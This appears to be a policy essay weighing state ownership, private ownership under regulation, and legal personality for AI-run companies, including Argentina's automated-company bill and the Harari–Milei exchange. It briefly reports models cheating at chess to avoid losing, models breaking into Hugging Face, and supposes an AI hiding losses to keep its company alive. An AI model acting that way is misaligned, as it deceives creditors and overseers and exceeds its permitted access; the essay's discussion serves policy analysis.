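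Some in Congress have at least considered going further. The Cairo Review quotes a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. According to Congress Docket, another bill, S. 2938, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and propose options for government oversight, and companies that broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. Both bills make it easier for later officials to propose a takeover, though neither is a plan for one.

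### How the Chinese state controls its AI companies

The Chinese government can often get its way without winning a lawsuit or buying a company. It registers models, allocates state business and computing power, and can review a company's cybersecurity and data handling. Officials also give informal instructions that companies would be unwise to ignore. In some cases the state holds a small stake with special powers. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained a seat on its board.

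The American government has many of these levers too. It buys AI services, controls chip exports and reviews models before release. But an American company can take the government to court, as Anthropic did, and has some chance of winning, whereas a Chinese company would find it very risky to defy the Communist Party in public. The Chinese state also owns large companies that build computing centres, and the agency in charge of them is pushing them to invest more. As private developers come to rely on this computing power, the state will be able to influence them by deciding who gets it.

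Beijing has reasons to stop short of owning AI companies. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private business in the Chinese economy, and official policy calls for AI that is "self-reliant and controllable", which does not require state ownership. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American ones already work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. By that measure, American companies work more closely with their government, although Beijing has more power to give companies orders.

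The Cairo Review suggests several events that could change Beijing's mind, including a company resisting instructions after becoming indispensable, a war over Taiwan or an American breakthrough. Beijing might also reconsider if it lost control over computing power, for example because developers relied on data centres abroad. Some Chinese developers already do, although the American chip rule of November 2026 is ending this access. Even then, the Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would start with stricter licences and direct orders, and seize a company only if those failed.

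### Staff who leave and weights that spread

A government that takes over an AI company cannot make its researchers stay. The US Constitution forbids forced labour, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. Employees could make the same threat to a new public owner, and Microsoft might again offer to hire them.

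Paying compensation could make this worse. Many researchers own shares, so a fair price would make them rich and give them less financial reason to keep working. Confiscating the shares would save that money but give the researchers a grievance. Schneier and Sanders accept that people who dislike civil-service pay may leave, but suggest that few private companies could offer more after a crash. Without a crash, if the government took over OpenAI while Google was still thriving, researchers could find better pay elsewhere.

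The government could keep more of the researchers by not making them civil servants. The University of California ran the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos for decades under a government contract, and a similar arrangement would allow higher pay and faster hiring. Aschenbrenner also expected patriotism and the scale of the project to attract researchers. Some would probably stay for those reasons. Others joined their companies to limit military uses of AI, and they would be most likely to leave if the takeover were for national security.

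How much copied weights matter depends on the purpose of the takeover. A single leak could defeat a security project that depends on exclusive control, but an agency that wants to translate documents or run a public chatbot loses little if somebody else has the same model. A company that expected a takeover would have time to move copies abroad, and its cloud providers might already hold some in other countries. Congress could threaten long prison sentences, but it could not recover a copy that a foreign government had obtained.

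Defenders of a takeover can reply that a stolen copy is less useful than it sounds. Running it for large numbers of users takes many advanced chips, which export controls make harder to get. Schneier and Sanders also argue that models lose their value within months, but that applies to the government's copy as well as the stolen one. If the researchers left for a competitor, the state could have an outdated model within a year, after paying more than a trillion dollars for it.

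## The case for private ownership under regulation

A government that leaves AI companies privately owned does not have to pay for them, and it loses nothing directly when their models go out of date. Defenders of private ownership add that competing companies find mistakes and cut prices faster than a state laboratory would, and that a government can regulate companies without owning shares in them. Most of these defenders accept some regulation, though they disagree about how much.

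### Competition and who bears the losses

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which training method or product will work, so several companies try different ones with their own money, and customers abandon the failures. A government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. Thierer expects it to protect existing companies, which would compete to please officials. He points out that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago.

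Prices so far support him. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Better chips and methods made that possible, but a monopolist could have kept much of the saving. Private companies also find faults in one another's products, as Amazon reportedly did with the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, although Amazon was Anthropic's business partner as well as its competitor.

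Competition is worse at correcting errors that hurt people other than the customer. Someone who gets bad answers from a chatbot can switch suppliers, but the victim of a cyberattack did not choose the model used in it. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Thierer's description of thousands of entrepreneurs fits the market for AI applications better than frontier development, where a handful of companies own most of the computing power.

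Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, is more concerned with losses, and asks in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) how the government would avoid leaving the public "holding the bag" if AI share prices fell. If the government bought all of OpenAI at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking in the autumn, and its value then fell back to its March 2026 level of $852 billion, taxpayers would lose $548 billion. A free 5% stake would lose about $27 billion in the same slump, which would matter mainly if the government had already promised the money.

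Private investors do not bear every loss either. Limited liability can leave victims unpaid, and a government may rescue a company it considers indispensable. The argument therefore works better for bad investments than for disasters, unless the law makes companies insure against the harm they could cause.

Masnick also doubts that companies would give up shares freely. He sees OpenAI's 5% offer as an attempt to appease Trump. Cato Institute (2026) similarly argues that a company that depends on the government for contracts, antitrust decisions and energy policy cannot bargain with it on ordinary market terms. Masnick would consider ways to share AI wealth if the companies came to dominate the economy, but he thinks this is still speculative.

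### Rules without shares

The US government owned no part of Anthropic when it made the company withdraw Fable 5 in June. It also has a great deal of power over defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing, though it typically has no direct stake in them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the sources of this power in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). The government issues security clearances, limits what contractors may tell foreigners, stations its own staff in their plants and can block foreign investors. As the main customer, it can also refuse to buy.

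Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. But several of his own examples show regulation going wrong without state ownership. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled the fares and routes of private airlines, and it protected the existing airlines so thoroughly that Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to reform it, helped to abolish it. More recently, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened the licences of private broadcasters whose coverage he disliked. Thierer's best example of the dangers of a state stake is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its golden share to block the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

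The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), another free-market group, distrusts specialised regulators as well as state owners. It says that federal control of communications, airspace and electricity made those industries rigid when they needed to adapt. But air travel is a poor example. When Congress ended the control of fares in 1978, it kept the safety rules of a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration. Over the following decades, fares fell after inflation and flying became safer. Air travel is therefore a strong model for defenders of private ownership of AI, but it includes the kind of specialised safety regulator that some of them dislike.

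### The Atomic Energy Commission

Both sides of the ownership debate cite the Atomic Energy Commission and its nuclear monopoly. The Commission took over the Army's bomb project on 1 January 1947. It inherited the laboratories and factories at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford, along with about 4,000 civilian government workers and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. Private companies and universities therefore did most of the work in the state's plants.

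In The Hill, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns for lower taxes, calls the Commission a cautionary tale. He argues that it put weapons ahead of electricity, which might otherwise have become almost free for consumers over time.

Erwin is right about the priorities. The United States had about 13 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 18,000 by 1960. In December 1951, one of the Commission's reactors produced enough electricity to light four bulbs, but the first full-scale American nuclear power station did not start until December 1957. Congress had let private companies own reactors from 1954, and a small private one in California was supplying the grid by October 1957.

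His claim about nearly free electricity is hard to believe. Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, and construction costs rose steeply in later decades, when private utilities owned most American reactors. Other countries moved faster with publicly owned reactors. The Soviet Union connected a small one to the grid in 1954. Britain opened a larger one in 1956, though its main purpose was to make plutonium for weapons. Cheap coal, and the secrecy that kept designs from American utilities, probably delayed nuclear power at least as much as state ownership did.

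Defenders of public ownership emphasise what government laboratories invented. Schneier and Sanders list nuclear power, spaceflight and telecommunications among the successes of public research. Tanglao (2024) quotes Alexander Hartley's essay *To Whom Does the World Belong?*, in which the entrepreneur Charles Jennings compares AI with nuclear energy. Hartley describes the US Atomic Energy Commission as relatively insulated from day-to-day politics. Its weapons work was less insulated, since the president had to approve its production of bombs every year.

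Private nuclear companies also relied heavily on the state. Insurers would not offer enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build without it. In 1957 Congress capped the liability for an accident at $560 million and promised that the government would cover $500 million of it, so investors did not bear the largest possible loss.

The Commission's record is a stronger warning about Aschenbrenner's secret, defence-first project than about the open agencies Schneier and Sanders want. It is weaker evidence about competition, because private companies had little of the knowledge they needed when Congress first let them compete.

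### How state-owned companies perform

Thierer quotes the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as reporting that politicians interfere in state-owned companies and use them for patronage. He does not say how much this costs. Economists have usually estimated the cost by studying what happens when governments sell such companies.

In *The Financial and Operating Performance of Newly Privatized Firms* (1994), Megginson, Nash and van Randenborgh examined 61 companies in 18 countries whose governments had sold some or all of their shares to the public. They compared the three years before each sale with the three years after. On average, profits rose from about 5.5% of sales to 8%, and sales per employee rose by about 11% after inflation. The companies also employed about 6% more people, which surprised the researchers. But the main comparison did not include similar companies that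 remained state-owned, and governments may have chosen to sell companies that were already improving.

Boardman and Vining's *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (1989) compared the 500 largest industrial companies outside the United States in 1983 by type of owner. After allowing for differences such as size, industry and country, it found that private companies were substantially more profitable than both state-owned companies and those with a mixture of state and private shareholders. Mixed companies were no more profitable than fully state-owned ones.

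In *Partial Privatization and Firm Performance* (2005), Nandini Gupta found that Indian state companies became more profitable and productive after the government sold minority stakes, even though it kept control. Gupta's explanation is that a share price gives investors a reason to watch managers and shows how well those managers are doing.

These studies are more relevant to Bernie Sanders's plan than to a passive stake like the one in Intel. They mostly cover older industries and governments that were selling shares, so they offer little evidence about what happens when a government buys a small stake in a successful technology company. Profit is also an incomplete measure of a state-owned company, which may lose money on purpose to keep prices low or protect jobs. Profit figures would not capture the benefit that the Illinois steelworkers presumably got from their plant staying open.

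### Letting the world buy shares

Private ownership leaves most of the world's people with no share in the leading AI companies. Bostrom proposes to change this through what he calls open global investment, in which one or more companies would develop AGI, sell shares to people and governments worldwide, and obey the laws of the country where they were based. The model is close to the present arrangement. Bostrom says he is not very confident in it, but wants to develop it so that people can compare it with other plans.

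In his main example, a single American company sells three classes of share with equal rights to profits but 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares reserved for founders. Rivals of the United States could invest too, perhaps capped at 20% for any one country.

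The US government could still ban unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make that promise more credible, the company could put some of its data centres and model weights abroad. Bostrom also suggests giving several foreign governments digital keys, so that enough of them acting together could shut down its American data centres if the US government seized the company.

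He compares this model with a national project like the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

| Bostrom's criterion | Open global investment | National project |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone who can afford shares, and countries that tax the profits | Mainly the citizens of one country |
| Funding | Mostly private investors and existing public funds | The government |
| Practicality | Uses existing companies and property law | Needs a new institution and may meet resistance from current owners |
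| Foreign rivals | Can invest, which may make them less eager to race | Have no stake and more reason to build their own or resort to sabotage |
| Checks on power | Company and government can restrain each other | The government holds both roles |

Bostrom supports his claim about who benefits with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to about 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *f* of people own everything in equal parts and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *f*. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project that benefited all of them equally, and nobody else, would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership is slightly less unequal, with a score between 0.90 and 0.92.

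This comparison works better for money than for influence. If 1% of the company's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the other 99% carried one, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. Americans who own no shares would also do better under the national project, and they can vote in American elections, unlike the foreigners who would gain from Bostrom's plan. Bostrom replies that charities and public funds could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and that taxes would spread the profits further.

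The promise to foreign investors is the weakest part of the plan. One Congress cannot stop the next from repealing a law, though shareholders could still claim just compensation for a taking. Investors could also keep their shares but lose access to the technology. If the June order had lasted, a foreign shareholder in Anthropic could have received dividends from a model that no foreigner was allowed to use. Bostrom accepts that rivals may build their own AI for this reason, and hopes only that investing would make them somewhat less eager to race. Washington also seems very unlikely to give other governments a switch for American data centres.

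Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. Competition usually lowers prices, but a single company with a large lead could pause to test its safeguards without being overtaken. If the government suppressed that company's competitors, however, defenders of private ownership could no longer use Thierer's main argument for it.

Anthropic's planned share sale would bring it closer to Bostrom's model in sharing profits but not in sharing control, because the public's shares would carry less than half the general vote.

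### The White House accord

Bostrom leaves safety rules to the host government. On 29 September 2026 the US government introduced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump signed with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports.

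NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies already took some of these steps or had promised to. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* notes that the accord sets no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. It also provides no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will work out standards among themselves. A company that lied about its audits might still face a claim for deceiving customers or investors under laws that predate the accord.

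The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. It would be more telling if an auditor could examine unreleased models and publish its findings, and if a company delayed a profitable release because of a bad report.

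Other industries have had trouble with this kind of checking. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In finance, companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the auditor of the energy company Enron approved misleading accounts before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by restricting the other services auditors could sell to their clients and by creating a public board to inspect auditors, which the AI accord does not have.

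### State laws and compulsory audits

States can impose rules that a company cannot abandon at will. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a milder law that does not require outside audits. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, disclose how far they use outside assessors, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

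California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's lease on the Colossus data centres costs about that much every 35 minutes, so the fine alone would not deter it. The law may still have some effect, because a company that publishes false information about its safety work risks a lawsuit as well as embarrassment. A compulsory audit would do more if the auditor had full access and the state could stop a release until the company fixed the problems the auditor found.

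These laws may not last. AP reports that members of Congress have not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones. A weak federal law that overrode state laws could leave the public with less protection than before.

### Slow legislation

Critics of self-policing say the public cannot wait for Congress. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Bills and drafts are circulating, and some lawmakers want developers to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. But there is no consensus on what a final law should contain, and Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by NEPM, says only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to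 the race between developers can reduce the risks.

Bostrom has a related worry that if AI advances quickly enough, ordinary rule-making will not keep up even when legislators agree. He suggests regular meetings between a company and a government task force, or government representatives inside the company.

The critics are right that the accord does not bind the companies, but that is little reason to prefer public ownership. Congress would also have to pass a law to buy the companies, and find trillions of dollars to do it, which is unlikely when legislators cannot agree even on audits. The government can already stop a private company from offering a model in an emergency, if only crudely, as the June order showed.

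If the government took over an AI company, a government director might see a worrying test result on the day it arrived, whereas a regulator might have to wait for the company to report it. Congress could remove most of that advantage by giving inspectors a permanent place inside AI companies. Federal examiners already work full-time at the largest American banks, which still belong to private shareholders.

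## The case for legal personality for companies run by AI

Regulators can inspect, fine or close a company because it is a legal person with an address, a bank account and directors. A business that an AI system runs by itself may have none of these. If a software agent orders $20,000 of computing time on credit and never pays, the supplier has to find the person who launched it, who may be anonymous, abroad or dead. Supporters of legal personality for AI-run companies want such a business to have a registered name and its own property, so that the supplier can sue it.

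Argentina's 2026 bill on automated companies contains a version of this idea. Several legal experts told CNA that Argentina would be the first country to pass such a law.

### Someone to sue

The argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Brensing (2026) points out in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that companies, foundations and states are all legal persons, and they have that status because it is useful. Whether an AI system might have interests of its own is a separate question.

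If a registered company signed the contract with the unpaid supplier, entity shielding would stop the founder's personal creditors from taking the money in the company's account before the supplier could. The tax office could demand accounts, and a court could freeze the company's assets or dissolve it. All this depends on the company having assets to seize, as the scholars Hadfield and Koh, whom Brensing quotes, also stress.

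Brensing expects the need for legal personality to grow as AI systems act with less supervision. When a self-driving car crashes because of something it learned, its manufacturer did not program that decision and its passenger did not make it. He also cites researchers at Google DeepMind on "orphan AI", a system that keeps running after the person responsible for it has disappeared. Courts can often still find a defendant for the car crash, such as the manufacturer. Finding one for an orphan system is much harder, but a system with nobody responsible for it is also unlikely to have registered as a company.

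In Brensing's own scheme, an AI system would run an operating company with a narrow purpose. A human-controlled holding company would own the operating company and bear ultimate liability. Baeyaert, in *Beyond Personhood*, would legally recognise AI only in particular high-stakes fields, such as financial services and medical diagnostics, and would also keep people ultimately accountable. Both proposals would therefore leave people with more responsibility than the plan Argentina's president has promised.

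The Argentine government also wants tax revenue. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, argues that if AI agents produce 90% of the world's output in ten years, they should pay their taxes in Argentina. His model is Ireland, which attracted the Apple subsidiary that owns the iPhone's software. MDZ's *Sociedades de inteligencia artificial* objects that Ireland gained output only on paper and never controlled the assets. An AI company registered in Buenos Aires could likewise run a foreign model on foreign servers. But Ireland collects a great deal of corporation tax from such companies, so the objection casts more doubt on hopes of an AI industry than on hopes of revenue.

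### Companies without members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued that existing law already allowed something similar. Infobae's *La empresa en un mundo sin nosotros* (2026) describes the method. Someone forms a limited liability company as its only member, or owner, and writes an operating agreement that hands management to an autonomous system. The founder then resigns. The company still exists and can own property, but it has no human members.

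Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that in some of these states the operating agreement could override this rule. A variant uses two companies, each the only member of the other. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, replied that such companies would help people escape responsibility and commit crimes. Brensing thinks that rules requiring companies to disclose their real owners have since dealt with part of this problem. That has been less true in the United States since 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed there from its disclosure rule.

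In 2021, Wyoming let decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) register as limited liability companies. A DAO keeps its rules and often its money in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share, and its members typically vote with digital tokens. The original law allowed such a program to manage the company, provided that somebody could update it. But Wyoming designed the law for groups of people who wanted limited liability, and DAOs still have members.

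In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special legal status as "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU has since concentrated on the people and companies behind the technology. Its new product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

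### What Milei promised and what the bill provides

President Javier Milei announced a new category of "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times on 3 June 2026, according to Compact's *The Meaning of Milei's AI Gamble*. He compared it with the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and wanted Buenos Aires to be for AI "what Amsterdam was for the age of sail". Infobae's *Clima de Negocios* (2026) reports that these companies would have full legal personality and limited liability, and that humans could take part but would not have to. Milei also promised low corporate tax and no regulation of AI. Shareholders could choose which country's corporate governance law applied to them, though the company would have to disclose its ultimate owners.

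The bill his government had sent to Congress in May is less radical. It would replace Argentina's 1972 company law, and much of it concerns ordinary matters such as digital records and shareholder disputes. It defines an automated company as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told CNA that these companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

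CNA reports that an automated company would need a human administrator, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. The company would be liable for any damage its AI caused. Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware thought it would be "too wild a first step to dispense with human agency entirely".

Not everyone reads the text this way. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original version allowed AI agents to fill a company's board. Sources also disagree about owners. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) treats human shareholders as optional, while according to Infobae's *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* (2026), every owner would still be a person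 or another company. CNA's account fits what the lawyers it interviewed expect. But if a law this unclear passed, courts might have to decide who was in charge of a company after it had hurt someone.

The bill also covers DAOs, in which AI could take part in governance and profit distribution. The Next Web reports that a DAO would need a human legal representative, a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation and, where money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. Token users would have to identify themselves. A government representative told CNA that DAOs that prefer anonymity could keep operating outside the law, without its benefits. That weakens the argument that legal personality gives victims someone to sue, because the operators who most want to avoid lawsuits would have the least reason to register.

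The Senate was debating the bill by 24 June, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). It then stalled until 11 August, when Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the government's senators had revived it. At a committee hearing that month, some experts praised the reform and others wanted the Senate to reject it. El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* adds that officials from two provinces accused the national government of taking over provincial powers, an objection unrelated to AI.

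On 20 August El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, would change the bill to require a responsible party for each automated company. This would rule out companies with no human involvement, which Milei had advertised. But the responsible party could be another company, as long as it was competent to control the AI systems. If that company also had few assets, victims could sue it too but would recover very little money.

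The bill was still in committee in late September and appears not to have reached a vote in either chamber by December 2026. Argentine bills normally lapse if neither chamber passes them by the end of the following parliamentary year, so Congress could take it up again in 2027. The government told CNA in July that no company had yet promised an investment because of the bill.

### The safeguards in Kargieman's proposal

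The bill draws on the work of Emiliano Kargieman, chief executive of the Earth-imaging satellite company Satellogic. Infobae's *Clima de Negocios* reports that he had been thinking about autonomous companies since about 2010 and took his ideas to Sturzenegger in 2025. He published a paper on the subject in April 2026.

His proposal includes oversight bodies, insurance, a human committee with joint liability and a switch to turn the system off. The AI expert Maximiliano Firtman told Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, that the Argentine bill does not specify any of these, and called it "un delirio", or madness.

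Joint liability would let a victim claim the whole loss from any one member of the committee, who would then have to recover the others' shares. Members would therefore have a strong reason to watch the AI and one another. Wealthy people might be reluctant to serve, although they could buy insurance. Bullrich's amendment would give one responsible party roughly the committee's role, but El Día's report does not mention joint liability for everything the company does.

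An off switch can stop further damage, but it compensates nobody and helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Pessarini cites the OpenAI models that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in 2026 as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical. Insurance would pay for past damage, and an insurer would have its own reasons to inspect the company and insist on a working switch.

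### Who pays for $5 million of damage?

Suppose an automated company owns $100,000 of computers and cash, and its AI system makes a mistake that costs other businesses $5 million. Under the Argentine draft, the company is liable for all of it but can pay only $100,000, so the victims go without $4.9 million. If the company also owes suppliers $150,000 and its creditors share its assets in proportion to what they are owed, the victims receive about $97,000.

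Victims could also try to sue the people behind the company. Pessarini reports that owners could lose personal assets and face prosecution if the harm was intentional. An administrator who failed to supervise the AI might also have to pay. But if a properly supervised system caused harm by mistake, victims could recover money only from the company's assets, unless they had a claim against the model's developer.

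Compulsory insurance would pay for the full loss if the law required at least $5 million of cover. With $1 million of cover, the insurer and the company would together pay $1.1 million. Under ordinary owner liability, owners answer for the debts of their business, so the amount paid would depend on their wealth. An owner with $2 million would lose all of it and the victims would still be $2.9 million short, while an owner with $10 million could pay in full.

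The table assumes the company has no other debts and leaves out any claim against the developer. The wealth figures for the administrator, the owner and the committee members are invented.

| Rule | The company pays | Others pay | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine draft, nobody personally at fault | $100,000 | Nothing | $4.9 million |
| Argentine draft, careless administrator with $300,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $4.6 million |
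| Committee like Kargieman's, five members with $500,000 each | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $2.4 million |
| Compulsory insurance of $1 million | $100,000 | $1 million | $3.9 million |
| Compulsory insurance of $5 million | Only its premium | $5 million | Nothing |
| Owner liability, one owner with $2 million | $100,000 | $2 million | $2.9 million |
| Owner liability, company without members | $100,000 | Nothing | $4.9 million |

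A human-run limited company with the same assets would also leave $4.9 million unpaid, so the draft is no worse here than ordinary company law. But Infobae's *Nueva ley de sociedades comerciales* points out that an automated company could do a large volume of business while owning little more than its computers. The same AI system could also run many companies at once. An investor with $5 million could split the money evenly among 50 of them, and the victims of one company could then claim only its $100,000.

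Limited liability also gives the owners less financial reason to prevent accidents. Suppose the company could cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1% by spending $20,000 a year on testing. The testing would prevent an average of $50,000 of damage a year, so it would be worth doing. But the owners stand to lose only $100,000, so it would save them an average of just $1,000 a year, far less than it costs. Under full insurance, the testing would cut the fair yearly premium, before the insurer's own costs, from $100,000 to $50,000, which would more than cover the cost of the testing.

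Compulsory insurance works only if insurers can estimate the risk and are willing to cover it. In the 1950s they were unwilling to offer enough cover for nuclear accidents, and they have less experience of AI-run companies than of most businesses. A company whose premium would be as large as its total assets might never open, which supporters of compulsory insurance consider a good result if the business is that dangerous.

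Milei argues that current law is inadequate by citing *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a case about owner liability. In 2021 a hacker stole about $55 million from users of bZx, a blockchain lending service, and some of them sued the DAO behind it. A federal court in California let their claim go ahead on the basis that the DAO could be a general partnership. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* explains that this would remove its members' limited liability. That would worry anyone who holds a DAO's tokens, but it gave the victims more people to sue. Milei's plan would give them a clearer defendant, though they might recover less money.

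### Harari's objections and Milei's reply

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei's article in the Financial Times within days. Milei replied on 18 June in an official statement, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026).

Harari's main objection is that executives can go to prison while AI systems cannot, so an AI might take risks that would deter a human (Buenos Aires Herald, *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*). Milei sees a contradiction, because Harari also argues that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI, which would do anything to avoid it. Milei concludes that an AI has more to lose than an executive and would therefore prefer to "stay strictly within the law", though he admits that nobody knows for sure.

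However, Harari's two claims are compatible. An AI determined to keep its company in business might be as willing to hide losses from creditors as to obey the law. It might also not care whether the company survives. Dissolving a company does not delete the model that ran it, and that model may be running many others. For now, financial penalties mainly deter the company's owners, who can lose only what they invested.

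Harari also expects AI to be unusually good at finding loopholes. The Perfil column *“Con la Inteligencia Artificial estamos invocando al demonio”, dijo Elon Musk* recounts his example, a Palisade Research study in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek cheated at chess to avoid losing. Milei replies that humans cheat as well, that legislators can close loopholes, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron. But Enron's former chief executive spent about 12 years in prison, a kind of punishment that Harari says an AI cannot receive. Milei promises that AI-run companies would face the same penalties as others. But the owners' personal liability depends on intent, and the lawyer Pablo Serdán asks in Pessarini's report how a court could establish malice in an algorithm with no will.

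Milei's best reply is that greater risk strengthens the case for legal personality. The more dangerous a business is, the more important it is to know which assets are available to pay claims against it, and he would rather have a claim on those assets than no protection. This argument is persuasive if the alternative is an anonymous program, but much less so if the alternative is a known owner who must pay for all the damage, because a limited company would then protect the owner from the victims' claims.

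A business can have legal personality without limited liability. In Argentina, a partnership called a *sociedad colectiva* can own property and go to court in its own name, while its partners remain liable for its debts. If an AI-run business used this form, people it harmed could sue the company, and its partners would be liable for any damages it owed. Milei's bill would abolish the *sociedad colectiva* and give existing ones a year to convert.

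Harari also fears that AI-run organisations could gain economic and political influence with no human directly responsible for their actions. Milei expects AI to make it easier to start a business, and many small companies to compete with one another as a result. He worries more about governments, because only they have a monopoly of power, while a company is always "one step away from irrelevance". He may be right about the number of companies, but many would probably rent their models from the same few developers, and a fault in one popular model could make thousands of small companies go wrong on the same day.

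Milei also expects the change to be gradual, because building up capital takes time and companies cannot sell more than people can afford. He compares legal personality to the shelter that Adam Smith and other Glasgow professors gave James Watt while Watt worked on the steam engine. By most accounts, Watt needed their help because a trade guild would not let him open a workshop. The story supports Milei's dislike of restrictions on new businesses but has little to do with who pays when a machine injures someone.

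The two men also disagree about the Dutch East India Company. Harari recalls that in 1619 it captured and burned the port of Jayakarta, in what is now Indonesia, and built Batavia there as the seat of its empire. He warns that Buenos Aires might become a new Batavia instead of a new Amsterdam. Milei answers that the company could do this only because the Dutch state had given it the power to use force, govern territory and sign treaties. He is right, and an automated company would have no such powers. But the company's profits went to Amsterdam while the people of Jayakarta suffered the harm. An automated company could also register in Buenos Aires and cause harm in Lima, and its victims there might have to go to an Argentine court to claim their share of the $100,000.

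## The case for certifying some AI systems as entities nobody may own

Even under Argentina's bill, people would own the automated company, and the company or its supplier would own the AI system that ran it. A more radical idea is to give some AI systems non-ownable status, meaning that nobody could own them. A public body would examine a system and, if it met a set standard, issue a certificate giving it this status.

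### What the certificate would do

No agreed text exists for such a certificate, but the simplest version would cancel an owner's powers over the system. Nobody could sell a certified system, give it away, leave it in a will or pledge it as security for a loan. Creditors could not claim it if its developer went bankrupt, and a government could not take it by eminent domain, even with compensation. The ban on ownership would have to cover the weights as well as the system's stored memories, because anyone who owned the weights could run a copy.

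The certificate would bar anyone from owning the system but leave many other legal arrangements possible. Regulators could still forbid the system to do dangerous work, and a court could order it to stop, much as courts can imprison people even though nobody owns them. Customers could hire the system if the law also let it make contracts. People it harmed could claim damages, though legislators would have to decide who paid. Others could still own the chips it ran on.

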